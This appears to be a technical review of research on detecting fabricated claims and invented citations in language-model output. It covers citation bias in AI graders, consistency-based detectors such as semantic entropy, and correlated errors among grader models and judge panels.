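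An out-of-place citation may be a sensible reason for a model to doubt a claim. On legal claims, DeepSeek V3.2 made errors in 7% of responses when the citation was also legal and in 36% when it came from another field. The benchmark therefore measures the effect of mismatched citations as well as invented ones. Its results are less informative about fabricated references that fit their claims, which are the kind generators usually produce.

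The labelling is another weak point. Qwen3-8B, the labeller, is a small model that missed some wrong answers in Han and colleagues' solar-cell test even when given the correct answer. People checked a sample of 1,500 responses, and the reported agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Labelling errors could still explain much of a rise of three or four points.

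The labeller could also only answer yes or no. When a citation is invented, a model may reasonably reply that it knows of no such paper by the cited author. That reply neither accepts nor denies the claim, but the labeller had to count it as one or the other. Claude Haiku 4.5 erred on 77% of true general knowledge claims that carried an invented citation, and some of those responses may have objected to the source rather than the fact.

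### Why earlier experiments disagreed

Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that fabricated citations could disrupt graders' judgments. Ye, Wang and colleagues followed this up in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024). They added fake citations to answers in 150 pairs and counted how often six graders kept their original choice. ChatGPT had the lowest rate, at 66% of pairs, and Claude 3.5 had the highest, at 87%.

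Verdicts also vary from run to run, so these figures need a baseline. When nothing changed, the same graders repeated their choice 86% to 93% of the time. The gap between this baseline and the rate with fake citations was 24 points for ChatGPT but only one for GPT-4-Turbo. Authority bias was therefore large in some early graders and hard to tell from noise in others. Ye and colleagues also observed graders giving the fake references as a reason for their choice, unlike the graders that did not mention labels.

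Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, got the opposite result. They added references to a model's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a grader compares each answer with a baseline model's. In one version, they appended genuine references on the general subject. In the other, they spread five to seven references through each answer and matched them to what GPT-4 had written on the same question. Scores from the grader, GPT-4o-mini, fell by 49% and 48%. The grader often labeled the references "unnecessary".

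That grader gave an overall preference score, which depends only partly on truth. In a separate test with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, Feuer and colleagues changed an important fact in every answer, and the score fell by 13%. Making the answers sarcastic cut it by 96%. A grader that weighs tone so much more heavily than accuracy can mark references down as clutter without assessing whether they make a claim more credible. The result for references shows that they did not raise the overall preference score, but it doesn't show how they would affect a verdict on accuracy.

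Wang and colleagues found a similar split within one study. Authority statements in favour of wrong answers lowered average accuracy by 11 to 17 points on four sets of factual questions. On four sets of human preferences, the change ranged from a loss of one point to a gain of eight. They suggest the gain came from models checking an answer more carefully when an authority statement supported it.

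Graders do not always prefer answers with more citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, all with citations. Four graders without access to the sources favoured answers that cited a wider variety of them. An increase of one standard deviation in variety was associated with a 5.2 to 7.5 percentage point higher chance of winning, compared with 1.8 points for human researchers, who could open the sources. The same increase in the number of citations was associated with a chance 12.8 points lower with one grader and 2.1 points lower with another, and had no clear association with the other two graders' choices. Other differences between the answers may explain part of these associations.

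A grader's existing knowledge probably matters too. Wang and colleagues read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and found that it deferred to an authority when it lacked confidence, sometimes abandoning a correct first judgment. Its accuracy fell by only 3 points in mathematics, from 94%, but by 17 points in history, from 69%. Chemistry fits this pattern less well, with a fall of 13 points from 91%.

If graders do defer more to citations when they are less certain, TruthfulQA may understate the problem. Its misconceptions are famous, and a strong grader was probably trained on many corrections of them. The grader is less likely to have learned the details of an obscure person or event, so an invented source may be the only apparent evidence it has.

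The results on prestige also conflict. In AuthorityBench, error rates differed by at most 3.7 points across four tiers of journals, with no steady trend from low to high. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) found a strong effect of rank when 11 models were told which answer a particular type of person favoured. On medical questions, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 lost 2 points of accuracy when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer and 36 when a board-certified physician did. It also became more confident in its errors. These prompts gave the person's rank and preferred answer explicitly, whereas a journal's name only implies its standing. The 11 models were also fairly small, and they were answering questions rather than grading.

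### What to write in the grading prompt

A specific warning is worth including, since Claude still got a fifth of the questions wrong when given a general instruction to avoid bias. The warning should tell the grader that it cannot confirm the source and should judge the claim from its own knowledge. It should probably add that an unconfirmed source is not evidence against the claim, to limit the suspicion seen in AuthorityBench. Yin and colleagues did not include that instruction, so its effect is unknown. The prompt's writer should test it on true and false claims, each with and without citations, and measure false alarms as well as recall.

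Another option is to remove the citation before grading, so that the grader does not have to ignore it. Khurana and colleagues did not test this as a remedy, but all seven of their models made fewer errors overall without citations. In six of the seven, a citation shortened to author and year did less harm than any other citation format.

Removing the citation only works when the claim can be graded without it, as "Phones die if charged past 100%" can. "Sokolov and colleagues found that phones die" is a claim about a paper that does not exist, so it would be false even if phones did die. To check it, someone has to look for the paper.

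## Checking whether repeated answers agree

A sampling-consistency detector samples several answers to the same question from the generator and treats disagreement among them as a sign of fabrication. This test needs only the generator, so it can be run before anyone looks for the paper. It relies on the tendency of a model to repeat a fact it has learned, whereas a model that is inventing an answer has many plausible options and is less likely to give the same one twice. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts at Kalai's birthday, so at least two of them were wrong.

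Repeated answers can vary because a model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a program then picks one. When a setting called temperature is 0, the program always picks the most probable token, so the answer hardly changes between runs. At 1, it draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model should put most of its probability on "footballer", so nearly every draw will agree. After "John Smith is a", the probability is spread over many professions, so the draws differ.

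### Comparing each sentence with new samples

That example comes from *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), which turned the idea into a detector that needs only the generator's text. The generator first writes an answer at temperature 0, then answers the same prompt 20 more times at temperature 1. A language model then checks each sentence of the first answer against each of the 20 samples, judging whether the sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The sentence's score is the average over the samples, so a birthplace scores 0.75 if the judgment is "no" for 15 samples and "yes" for the other 5.

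Manakul and colleagues tried four other ways of comparing answers. They measured the similarity of sentences, wrote multiple-choice questions about the first answer and tried to answer them from the samples, and used a small model trained to spot contradictions. In the crudest method, they counted how often words appeared in the samples and found the rarest word in each sentence of the first answer.

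The researchers tested all five methods on 238 Wikipedia-style passages about people, written by GPT-3. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. Each method was scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Random scores would get 73.0. Asking a language model scored 93.4, the contradiction model 92.5 and the word count 85.6. GPT-3's own token probabilities scored between 80.7 and 87.5, depending on how the researchers combined them.

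Finding wholly invented sentences was harder in passages that were only partly invented. The best method scored 53.2, compared with 29.7 for random scores. Replacing the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised this to 65.3, so resampling was a useful substitute for a source, but less effective than one paragraph of the right source.

### Counting meanings instead of wordings

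"Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are three different strings but one answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group the samples by meaning before they measure disagreement. The generator answers a question ten times at temperature 1. A language model then compares the answers, and two of them go into the same cluster if each implies the other in the context of the question. The last step is to compute the entropy over the clusters:

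H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of a cluster, and the sum runs over all clusters. The simplest version uses the cluster's share of the samples as p. Suppose ten answers about who founded a small museum fall into clusters of 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1. The cluster of 4 contributes 0.37, the cluster of 3 contributes 0.36, and each single answer contributes 0.23, for a total of about 1.42 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ten different answers would give 2.30, the highest value possible with ten samples. Ten identical answers give 0 whether they are true or invented, so this check misses a fabrication that the model repeats every time.

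Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.698 for P(True). One question was about the function of STARD10, a protein that transfers lipids. Three of Llama 2's sampled answers gave different functions: shaping the cell's skeleton, regulating cell division in reproduction, and controlling the breakdown of fat.

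Long answers need an extra step because two versions may give the same facts in a different order. For example, the second sentence of a biography may be about the person's family in one version and career in the other. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Averaging the entropy of the answers over these questions detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

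Farquhar and colleagues call an error a "confabulation" only if it varies across random samples of the model's answer, and they say their method does not address errors a model makes consistently. Their test still counted every wrong answer, so the score of 0.790 already reflects the method's failure to catch some consistent errors.

### Asking who wrote a reference

References suit this approach well because each one has details a model can be asked to recall. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) asked each of six models for five reference titles on each of 200 computer science topics. They counted a title as fabricated if a web search for the exact title found nothing. This rule agreed with each of four human experts on at least 99 of 100 titles. GPT-4 fabricated 46.8% of its 1,000 titles.

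The researchers then questioned each model about its own titles in two ways. For the direct query, they asked ten times whether the reference existed and recorded the share of "yes" answers. For the indirect query, they asked in three separate sessions who wrote it, so that no answer could influence another. The model then estimated how much the author lists overlapped, from 0 to 100%, and the average estimate was the title's score. The idea came from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask for descriptions. Witnesses can easily agree on a false "yes" but are less likely to invent the same description.

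For GPT-4, the plainest direct query had a slightly higher AUROC than the author query (0.887 versus 0.878), but the author query was the best single method for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Using separate sessions therefore helped the two weaker models more than GPT-4, although neither kind of query worked well on the smallest Llama models. Averaging direct and indirect queries gave the best result for every model.

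GPT-4 sometimes credited an invented title to the same authors across sessions. It made up *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and in all three sessions credited it to Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote the real textbook *Introduction to Operations Research*. In two sessions out of three, it credited the invented *Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization* to John Tukey, who wrote the classic *Exploratory Data Analysis*. An invented title built from a real one can therefore look real when repeated answers are compared, because the model keeps naming whoever wrote the real work.

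### Fabrications that repeat

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often models repeat the same wrong answer and how this affects detectors. They recorded a model's answer at temperature 0 and drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. If the first answer was wrong and all 15 samples had the same meaning as it, they called the error self-consistent. If at least one sample differed in meaning, they called the error inconsistent.

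They counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in five Qwen2.5 and four Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science questions from SciQ and general knowledge questions from TriviaQA. Inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models grew, but the number of self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. Larger models therefore make fewer errors overall, but a larger share of those errors will pass a resampling test.

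To compare detectors fairly, Tan and colleagues built test sets with equal numbers of each kind of error and equal numbers of correct answers. The table gives AUROC for answers from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Detector | SciQ, inconsistent errors | SciQ, self-consistent errors | TriviaQA, inconsistent errors | TriviaQA, self-consistent errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
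| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Cross-model probe | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Semantic entropy performs much worse on self-consistent errors partly because it measures variation between answers, and the researchers selected errors that showed none. If every self-consistent error has an entropy of 0, and so does a share f of the correct answers, the AUROC is f/2 and cannot exceed 0.5. The measured AUROCs ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 across the four models tested. The few above 0.5 probably arose because the detector drew its own ten samples, some of which varied.

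The other detectors' losses are more informative because they do not compare samples. Token probability, P(True) and the ordinary probe still lost between 0.12 and 0.22 on self-consistent errors, so an error that a model repeats also tends to look confident by other measures.

A probe is a small neural network that reads a language model's internal activity while the model processes an answer. Tan and colleagues trained theirs on answers already labelled right or wrong. To improve it, they looked for another model that was unlikely to repeat the same errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This figure excludes any errors that the two models shared but did not both repeat every time.

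The cross-model probe gives the question and the generator's answer to a second model, the verifier, and trains another probe on the verifier's activity. The final score is

(1 − λ) × generator's probe + λ × verifier's probe

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1, chosen on a separate set of labelled answers. Adding the verifier raised AUROC on self-consistent errors by 0.01 to 0.08 when the probes were trained and tested on the same set of questions. When they were trained on one set and tested on the other, the gain was 0.05 to 0.10.

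The choice of verifier mattered. On Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors in SciQ, the generator's own probe scored 0.825. The score rose to 0.845 with Llama 3.2 3B as verifier, 0.869 with Qwen2.5-72B and 0.879 with Llama 3.1 70B. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best λ was 1, which ignores the generator's activity. Much of the benefit may therefore come from reading a more capable model rather than from combining two. This also suggests that the method could work on answers from a closed model, as long as the verifier is open. The method takes little compute because the verifier reads the answer only once, but someone must first label enough answers to train the probe.

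### What later training and long answers do

The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant appears to make fabrications more repeatable. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters before and after this training, on about 22,000 factual questions. They counted wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. Each model produced between 38 and 104 such errors before the training and between 560 and 2,061 after it.

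Huang and colleagues then resampled the trained models' confident errors ten times at temperature 0.7, and 68.4% repeated the same fabrication. They report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for the original models and 0.51 for the trained ones. The 0.51 is hard to reconcile with Farquhar and colleagues' result of about 0.79, which came from models that had also been trained to follow instructions. Huang and colleagues give the 0.51 while discussing confident errors, so it may describe only those errors and not all wrong answers.

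In a long answer, one fabrication can also make the next one vary less. Once a biography contains an invented employer, the model writes the following sentences to fit it. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first fabrication in a run with those directly after it, in answers from four Qwen3 models. The later ones had 28–34% lower semantic entropy and were nearly four times as common (10,900 against 2,858). The comparison includes only unsupported claims, so it does not give the detector's recall or false alarm rate. But it implies that a threshold set on first fabrications would miss more of the later ones.

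### Correct answers that vary

Repeated answers can disagree even when the original answer is correct. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a question about whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given college. ChatGPT answered correctly at temperature 0, but several of its samples at a higher temperature were wrong, so a consistency check would have flagged the correct answer. Agrawal and colleagues saw a similar problem when a model could produce the titles of real papers but could not recall their authors.

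Other false alarms come from how the answers are compared. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples said 1998 and others said 1 October 1998. The year does not imply the day, so the answers went into separate clusters and semantic entropy wrongly signalled a fabrication. Answers can also differ because a question has several right answers. For example, the number of jurors in a criminal trial depends on the jurisdiction.

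Zhang and colleagues propose varying the question as well as the random draw. Their example is "Is 3691 a prime number?" It is, but ChatGPT kept answering that 7 and 13 divide it. Asked whether 3691 can be divided only by 1 and itself, it gave the right answer. Their method, SAC3, works as follows:

1. A language model writes ten rewordings of the question and discards any that change its meaning.
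2. The generator answers each rewording once.
3. A language model compares each new question and answer with the original pair. It has to read the questions too, because "yes" to one wording can mean the same as "no" to another.
4. The score is the share of pairs that disagree with the original.

Rewording the questions raised AUROC from 0.659 to 0.994 on questions about prime numbers and from 0.561 to 0.997 on questions about senators. Both results overstate how well the method works, because every number in the first set was prime and the correct answer to every senator question was "no". A rewording that merely pushed the model towards one answer would have scored just as well. Two sets of open questions provide a better test, and on these AUROC rose from 0.742 to 0.813 and from 0.705 to 0.772. Having a second model answer the reworded questions raised the 0.813 to as much as 0.880 but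 lowered the 0.772 to 0.727 or less.

Rewording the question probably helps less with an invented reference, because every version has to include the title, and the title led GPT-4 to Hillier and Lieberman.

### Current models and combined signals

Most of these results come from older models. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 detectors on Llama 3.3 70B and three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4), with ten samples per question in most tasks. Semantic entropy did poorly. On GPT-5.4, its AUROC ranged from 0.481 to 0.624 across seven tasks.

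The main reason was that the samples often formed a single cluster. Among questions the model got wrong, this happened for 39% in a set of ambiguous questions and 99% in a set of financial summaries. A single cluster has an entropy of 0, so a detector that flagged every question with an entropy above 0 could catch at most 61% of the errors in the first set and 1% in the second.

Part of this failure comes from the clustering, not the models. Pawar and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and clustered answers whose lists were similar enough, rather than testing whether the answers implied each other. Two summaries that differ in one figure can easily end up in the same cluster. In one error from their finance questions, the model gave a date in 2021 instead of the same day in 2022. When the researchers used the degree of similarity instead of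 sorting answers into clusters, AUROC on GPT-5.4's financial summaries rose from 0.492 to 0.750, because the samples had differed in ways the clusters hid.

The study also combined disagreement between samples with token probabilities, which some developers provide with the text. TopK adds the model's average uncertainty among the most likely tokens to the variation in its confidence between samples. CoCoA multiplies the model's uncertainty about its main answer by that answer's average difference from the samples. Stacked is a classifier trained on many such signals from labeled answers. The table shows AUROC on GPT-5.4 and omits a task with only 30 examples. CoCoA and Stacked each have several versions, and the table includes one of each.

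| Task | Semantic entropy | Degree of similarity | TopK | CoCoA | Stacked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Finance and law facts | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 | 0.580 | 0.714 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 | 0.670 | 0.629 |
| Multi-step questions | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 | 0.681 | 0.720 |
| Questions about a passage | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 | 0.621 | 0.660 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 | 0.694 | 0.630 |
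| Reading handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 | 0.770 | 0.808 |

No detector scored best for every combination of model and task. Stacked had or shared the best score in 11 of the 26 combinations and was within 0.05 of the best in 20. Each task had at most 200 examples, and on every task the top detector's margin of error overlapped with that of at least one other detector.

When all the samples agreed, token probabilities helped identify wrong answers in many cases, but not reliably. Depending on the task, 21–56% of these wrong answers had a lower TopK score than the typical correct answer. A fabrication that the model repeats with high confidence can therefore pass both the agreement check and the token-probability check.

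*BEACON* (2026) combines 31 signals, including whether answers stay stable when the question is reworded and whether the model's written reasoning is consistent. Its best run had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.595 for semantic entropy alone and 0.579 for approximations of SelfCheckGPT on the same benchmark. Combining signals helps, but this method would require computing all 31 for every answer.

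### Choosing the samples, the temperature and the unit

A few samples give most of the benefit. When Manakul and colleagues ranked whole passages by accuracy, the correlation with human ratings was 0.765 with 4 samples and 0.783 with 20. Pawar and colleagues tried 3 to 20 samples and got the best average results with 10, although the best number varied by task. Zhang and colleagues recommend two to four rewordings. Extra samples do little to expose a fabrication that the model repeats consistently. If a model gives the same invention 99% of the time, there is a 90% chance that ten samples will all repeat it and an 82% chance that 20 will.

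A low temperature hides a model's uncertainty, while a high one makes it stray from facts it has learned. For Pawar and colleagues' trained classifiers, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.2 lowered AUROC on ambiguous questions from 0.700 to 0.461, but raised it on multi-step questions from 0.634 to 0.706. Since no setting is best for every task, a developer should choose the temperature and the flagging threshold using a sample of questions with known answers. Changing the temperature also changes which errors count as self-consistent, so figures measured at 0.5 and 0.7 are not directly comparable.

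The unit of comparison should usually be an atomic claim, because one sentence can contain both a true statement and a false one. Each claim should become an open question, such as who wrote a paper or where someone was born, instead of a request to confirm it. Chakrabarti's results also suggest asking the question in a new session, because the earlier text may lead the model to repeat the invention.

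Checking whether repeated answers agree multiplies the number of model calls. The passages in the SelfCheckGPT test averaged eight sentences, so checking one against 20 samples took about 160 comparisons, plus the calls to generate the samples. Sorting ten answers by meaning takes a language model 18 checks if they all agree and up to 90 if they all differ. Asking a model three times who wrote a reference and comparing the answers takes about six calls per reference. Agrawal and colleagues describe their method as "impractically expensive" and note that looking titles up in a publication index would be more accurate.

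Disagreement between repeated answers is a good reason to look a claim up, but fabrications repeat too often for agreement to replace the lookup. Resampling also requires access to the generator and its prompt, which a journal editor who suspects that a model wrote part of a manuscript usually doesn't have. The editor can still ask another model who wrote each cited work, but the result depends on what that model has learned.

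## Adding a second model, and the errors two models share

Developers often use one company's model to grade another's output because they expect the two to make different mistakes, in which case the grader will reject most of the generator's fabrications. If the models share many mistakes, the grader will approve many fabrications, and its approval will make them look better checked than they are.

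### Why developers choose a different model

One reason is that models are poor graders of their own work. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on questions about medical images. Each model graded wrong answers from all six, in a new session and without being told which model had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when a model graded itself, even after adjusting for how lenient each grader was and how convincing each generator's errors were. If a grader would otherwise accept half of the wrong answers, that increase would raise the share to between 70% and about 90%.

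When the models answered the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, 79% of the new answers were the same as the old ones or compatible with them, so hiding the original answer did not solve the problem.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared self-grading with grading by other models, using 37 models and nine benchmarks. They measured the gain from a grader as the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the share of all answers that are right. If a generator gets 60% of its answers right and 75% of the accepted ones are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were smallest when a model graded itself, larger when it graded other models in its family (a series of related models, such as Llama 3), and largest when it graded models from other families. Graders also accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions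 resembled the generator's.

The gains were larger for mathematics and logic puzzles than for questions that rely on knowledge. A grader can check a completed sudoku much faster than it can solve one, but it has to know a date to check it. The case for a second model is therefore weaker for invented facts than the overall averages suggest.

### How often two models accept the same false claim

False agreement occurs when two models both accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate its rate from a standard result in statistics:

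false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that the first and second models accept, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent, positive if the models tend to accept the same false claims, and negative if they tend to accept different ones. The first term, p₁p₂, is the share of false claims that both models would accept if their errors were independent. The second term is the extra overlap due to correlation. Its square root is the product of the two models' standard deviations, which converts ρ into a share of claims.

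Suppose a generator treats 20% of a set of false claims as true, a grader accepts 10% of the same set, and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.3. If the errors were independent, both models would accept 2% of the claims. The correlation adds 0.3 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 3.6%, for a total of 5.6%. Out of 1,000 false claims, the generator treats 200 as true, and the grader accepts 56 of those, or 28%, compared with 10% of false claims overall.

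Chen and colleagues used ρ differently in their formula for closed-book grading, where it was the chance that the grader repeats the generator's mistake. That chance corresponds to the 28% here.

False agreement cannot exceed the smaller of the two error rates. In the example, that limit is 10%, which the models would reach if ρ were 0.67. The grader would then accept half of the false claims that the generator treats as true.

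A more accurate grader can help as much as a more independent one. If the grader accepted only 5% of false claims and ρ stayed at 0.3, the 28% would fall to 18%. Halving ρ to 0.15 would lower it to 19%. If the more independent grader were less accurate and accepted 15% of false claims, the figure would fall only to 26%.

### Questions about things that do not exist

Questions about invented concepts are a useful test of what models share, because no model can have learned the answers. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Imagination*, had 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families write 8,840 multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts in 17 college subjects. One question, by GPT-4o, was which celestial event heralds the return of the Enlightened Sage Paulasha in the "Zorban faith". The options included the Eclipse of the Twin Moons and the Rising of the Blue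 Comet. The model that wrote each question also chose its "correct" answer. All 13 models then answered the questions in new sessions, with the options shuffled.

The models wrote half of the questions directly. For the other half, they first wrote a textbook-style paragraph about the concept and then a question based on it. The answering models never saw the paragraph. With four options, guessing would match the question writer's answer 25% of the time. Excluding questions they refused to answer, the models matched it 54% of the time on the direct questions and 86% of the time on the paragraph-based ones. Claude 3 Opus answered only 44% of the direct questions but 87% of the others.

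Some of the agreement came from clues in the options. For most of the question writers, the "correct" answer to a paragraph-based question was the longest option more than half the time. Still, always picking the longest option would score well below 86%. The researchers tried to answer 340 of the questions themselves and did much worse than the models.

The agreement may come from the models' training text. Most models from before ChatGPT scored at or just above chance, including one with 20 billion parameters. Two newer models with 7 and 8 billion parameters did well even before their training as assistants. Zhou and colleagues therefore suspect the training text, but they could not check because developers had not published most of it.

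The answering model in the experiment only had to pick, from options already written, the one that the question writer preferred, so the experiment does not show that two models would invent the same concept. But a grader is in a similar position, since it also sees a finished invention and has to decide whether it looks right.

Models were better at recognising fiction when asked about it directly. In one test, the researchers added a fifth option stating that the concept did not exist. In another, they showed a model the invented paragraph and asked whether it described a real concept. The models identified the fiction much more often in the second test. The paragraph may have made this easier by giving them more to judge, but Jung and Gonen also found that models fabricated less when asked whether something existed. Both results support asking a grader about each name separately.

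No one seems to have directly replicated this experiment with newer models. The closest later evidence is from Jung and Gonen, who gave six models the same 62,411 invented terms and names. Gemma 3 12B supplied content in 73.3% of its answers and Llama 3.1 8B in only 7.3%, so models can differ greatly in how readily they accept inventions. Part of the difference is general caution, since models that declined to answer about invented concepts more often also tended to decline more often about real ones. A very cautious second model could catch many fabrications but raise too many false alarms to be useful.

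### Fifteen models judging the same claims

Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement directly in 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets, including simple factual statements, TruthfulQA and film reviews.

The researchers asked each model whether a claim was true and recorded the probability of "Yes". They also trained probes, which were simple linear classifiers, to read the verdict from the model's internal activity. The models answered "Yes" very readily, so pairs of models both accepted 30.2% of the false claims. When the researchers raised the threshold for the probability of "Yes" until each model accepted as many claims as its probe did, that share fell to 13.3%. Pairs of probes both accepted 9.1%. The probes did better because they were more accurate, although their errors were at least as correlated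 as those in the models' answers.

The comparison of families used the probes, not the models' answers. One kind of probe separates true claims from false ones using the average activity for each, and the other uses logistic regression.

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---:|---:|
| Error correlation, averaging probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, averaging probe | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
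| False agreement, logistic probe | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Choosing models from different families reliably made their errors less correlated but barely changed false agreement. By the formula, only about half of the false agreement came from correlation, so a clear drop in correlation reduced false agreement by only about one percentage point. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs of models, a far larger difference than the one between same-family and different-family pairs.

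Two of the five families had only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average, which made the cross-family pairs look worse. Without them, false agreement with the averaging probe was still 9.8% within families and 8.9% across families, and with the logistic probe it was 8.4% for both. The difference with the averaging probe was no longer statistically clear when the researchers compared only models of similar size.

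This is good evidence against assuming that a second model from a different family solves the problem, but it does not show how much family matters when models grade fabricated text. The models judged fixed claims rather than each other's writing, and Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output. Some of the datasets also test reading more than memory, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, which is a very different task from recognising an invented journal article.

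### Finding shared errors without knowing the truth

Calculating false agreement normally requires labeling the claims as true or false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove without labels that some shared errors exist. They pair each claim with its complement, so exactly one of the two is true. For example, they pair "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" with "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both statements, they share that error.

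The share of pairs in which both models accept both the true and the false statement is called the consistency floor, because false agreement, the share in which both accept the false statement, cannot be lower. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false statement in 10 of them. If they also both accept the true statement in 6 of those 10, false agreement is 10% and the floor is 6%.

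The floor misses the other four errors because at least one of the models accepts the false statement and rejects the true one. That model's answers are wrong but consistent, so they look the same as correct answers. With the stricter threshold for "Yes", the floor accounted for 30–78% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. On three of the datasets, 8–37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, but the floor could prove only 2–11% false.

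This limitation matters for fabricated references because a model that classifies an invented paper as real will consistently accept "This paper exists" and reject "This paper does not exist". Valid complements also require careful wording. "The paper appeared in 2020" and "The paper appeared in 2021" are not complements, because both are false if the paper does not exist.

The researchers also trained a classifier to rank the claims that both models accepted by how likely they were to be false. With the averaging probe, its AUROC was 0.82 on the dataset it was trained on, but only about 0.65 on a new one. Probing both models worked no better than probing the better one alone. A logistic probe trained to tell true claims from false ones scored 0.90. As with Tan and colleagues' cross-model probe, a stronger second model appears to be more useful than combining two.

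### Grades that come out too high

Shared errors can also distort the scores that developers use to compare models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, covering 71 models and 14,042 questions on HELM, and 349 models and 12,032 questions on Hugging Face. When two models were both wrong on HELM, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

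The researchers then used the most accurate model from each company as a grader, treating its answers as the answer key. This is how a closed-book grader works in Chen and colleagues' model. Each grader inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, a generator gets 60 of 100 questions right and a grader gets 80 right. Both are right on 55 and both are wrong on 15. If they choose the same wrong answer on 9 of those 15, the grader accepts 55 right answers and 9 wrong ones. The generator then scores 64% instead of 60%, even though the grader also rejected 5 right answers. When the generator is more accurate than the grader, the grader rejects more right answers than it accepts wrong ones, so the generator's score is too low.

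More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key could cause some of this, since accurate models would then agree on a right answer that the key counts as wrong. But the pattern is a problem for anyone who picks another leading model as a second grader.

Choosing a second model from a different company does not guarantee a different model. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

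### Panels of graders

If one extra grader helps a little, a panel of several might help more. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine graders from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The graders had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the most common answer among 100 people. A formula from survey statistics converts the correlation between the graders' errors into a number of independent votes:

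effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

With nine graders (k) and an average correlation (r) of 0.391 between two graders' errors, the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more graders with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/r, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was correct 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single grader. On two other sets of sentences, the best grader beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. However, a developer would need labelled examples to know which grader was best. All nine graders agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02% of them.

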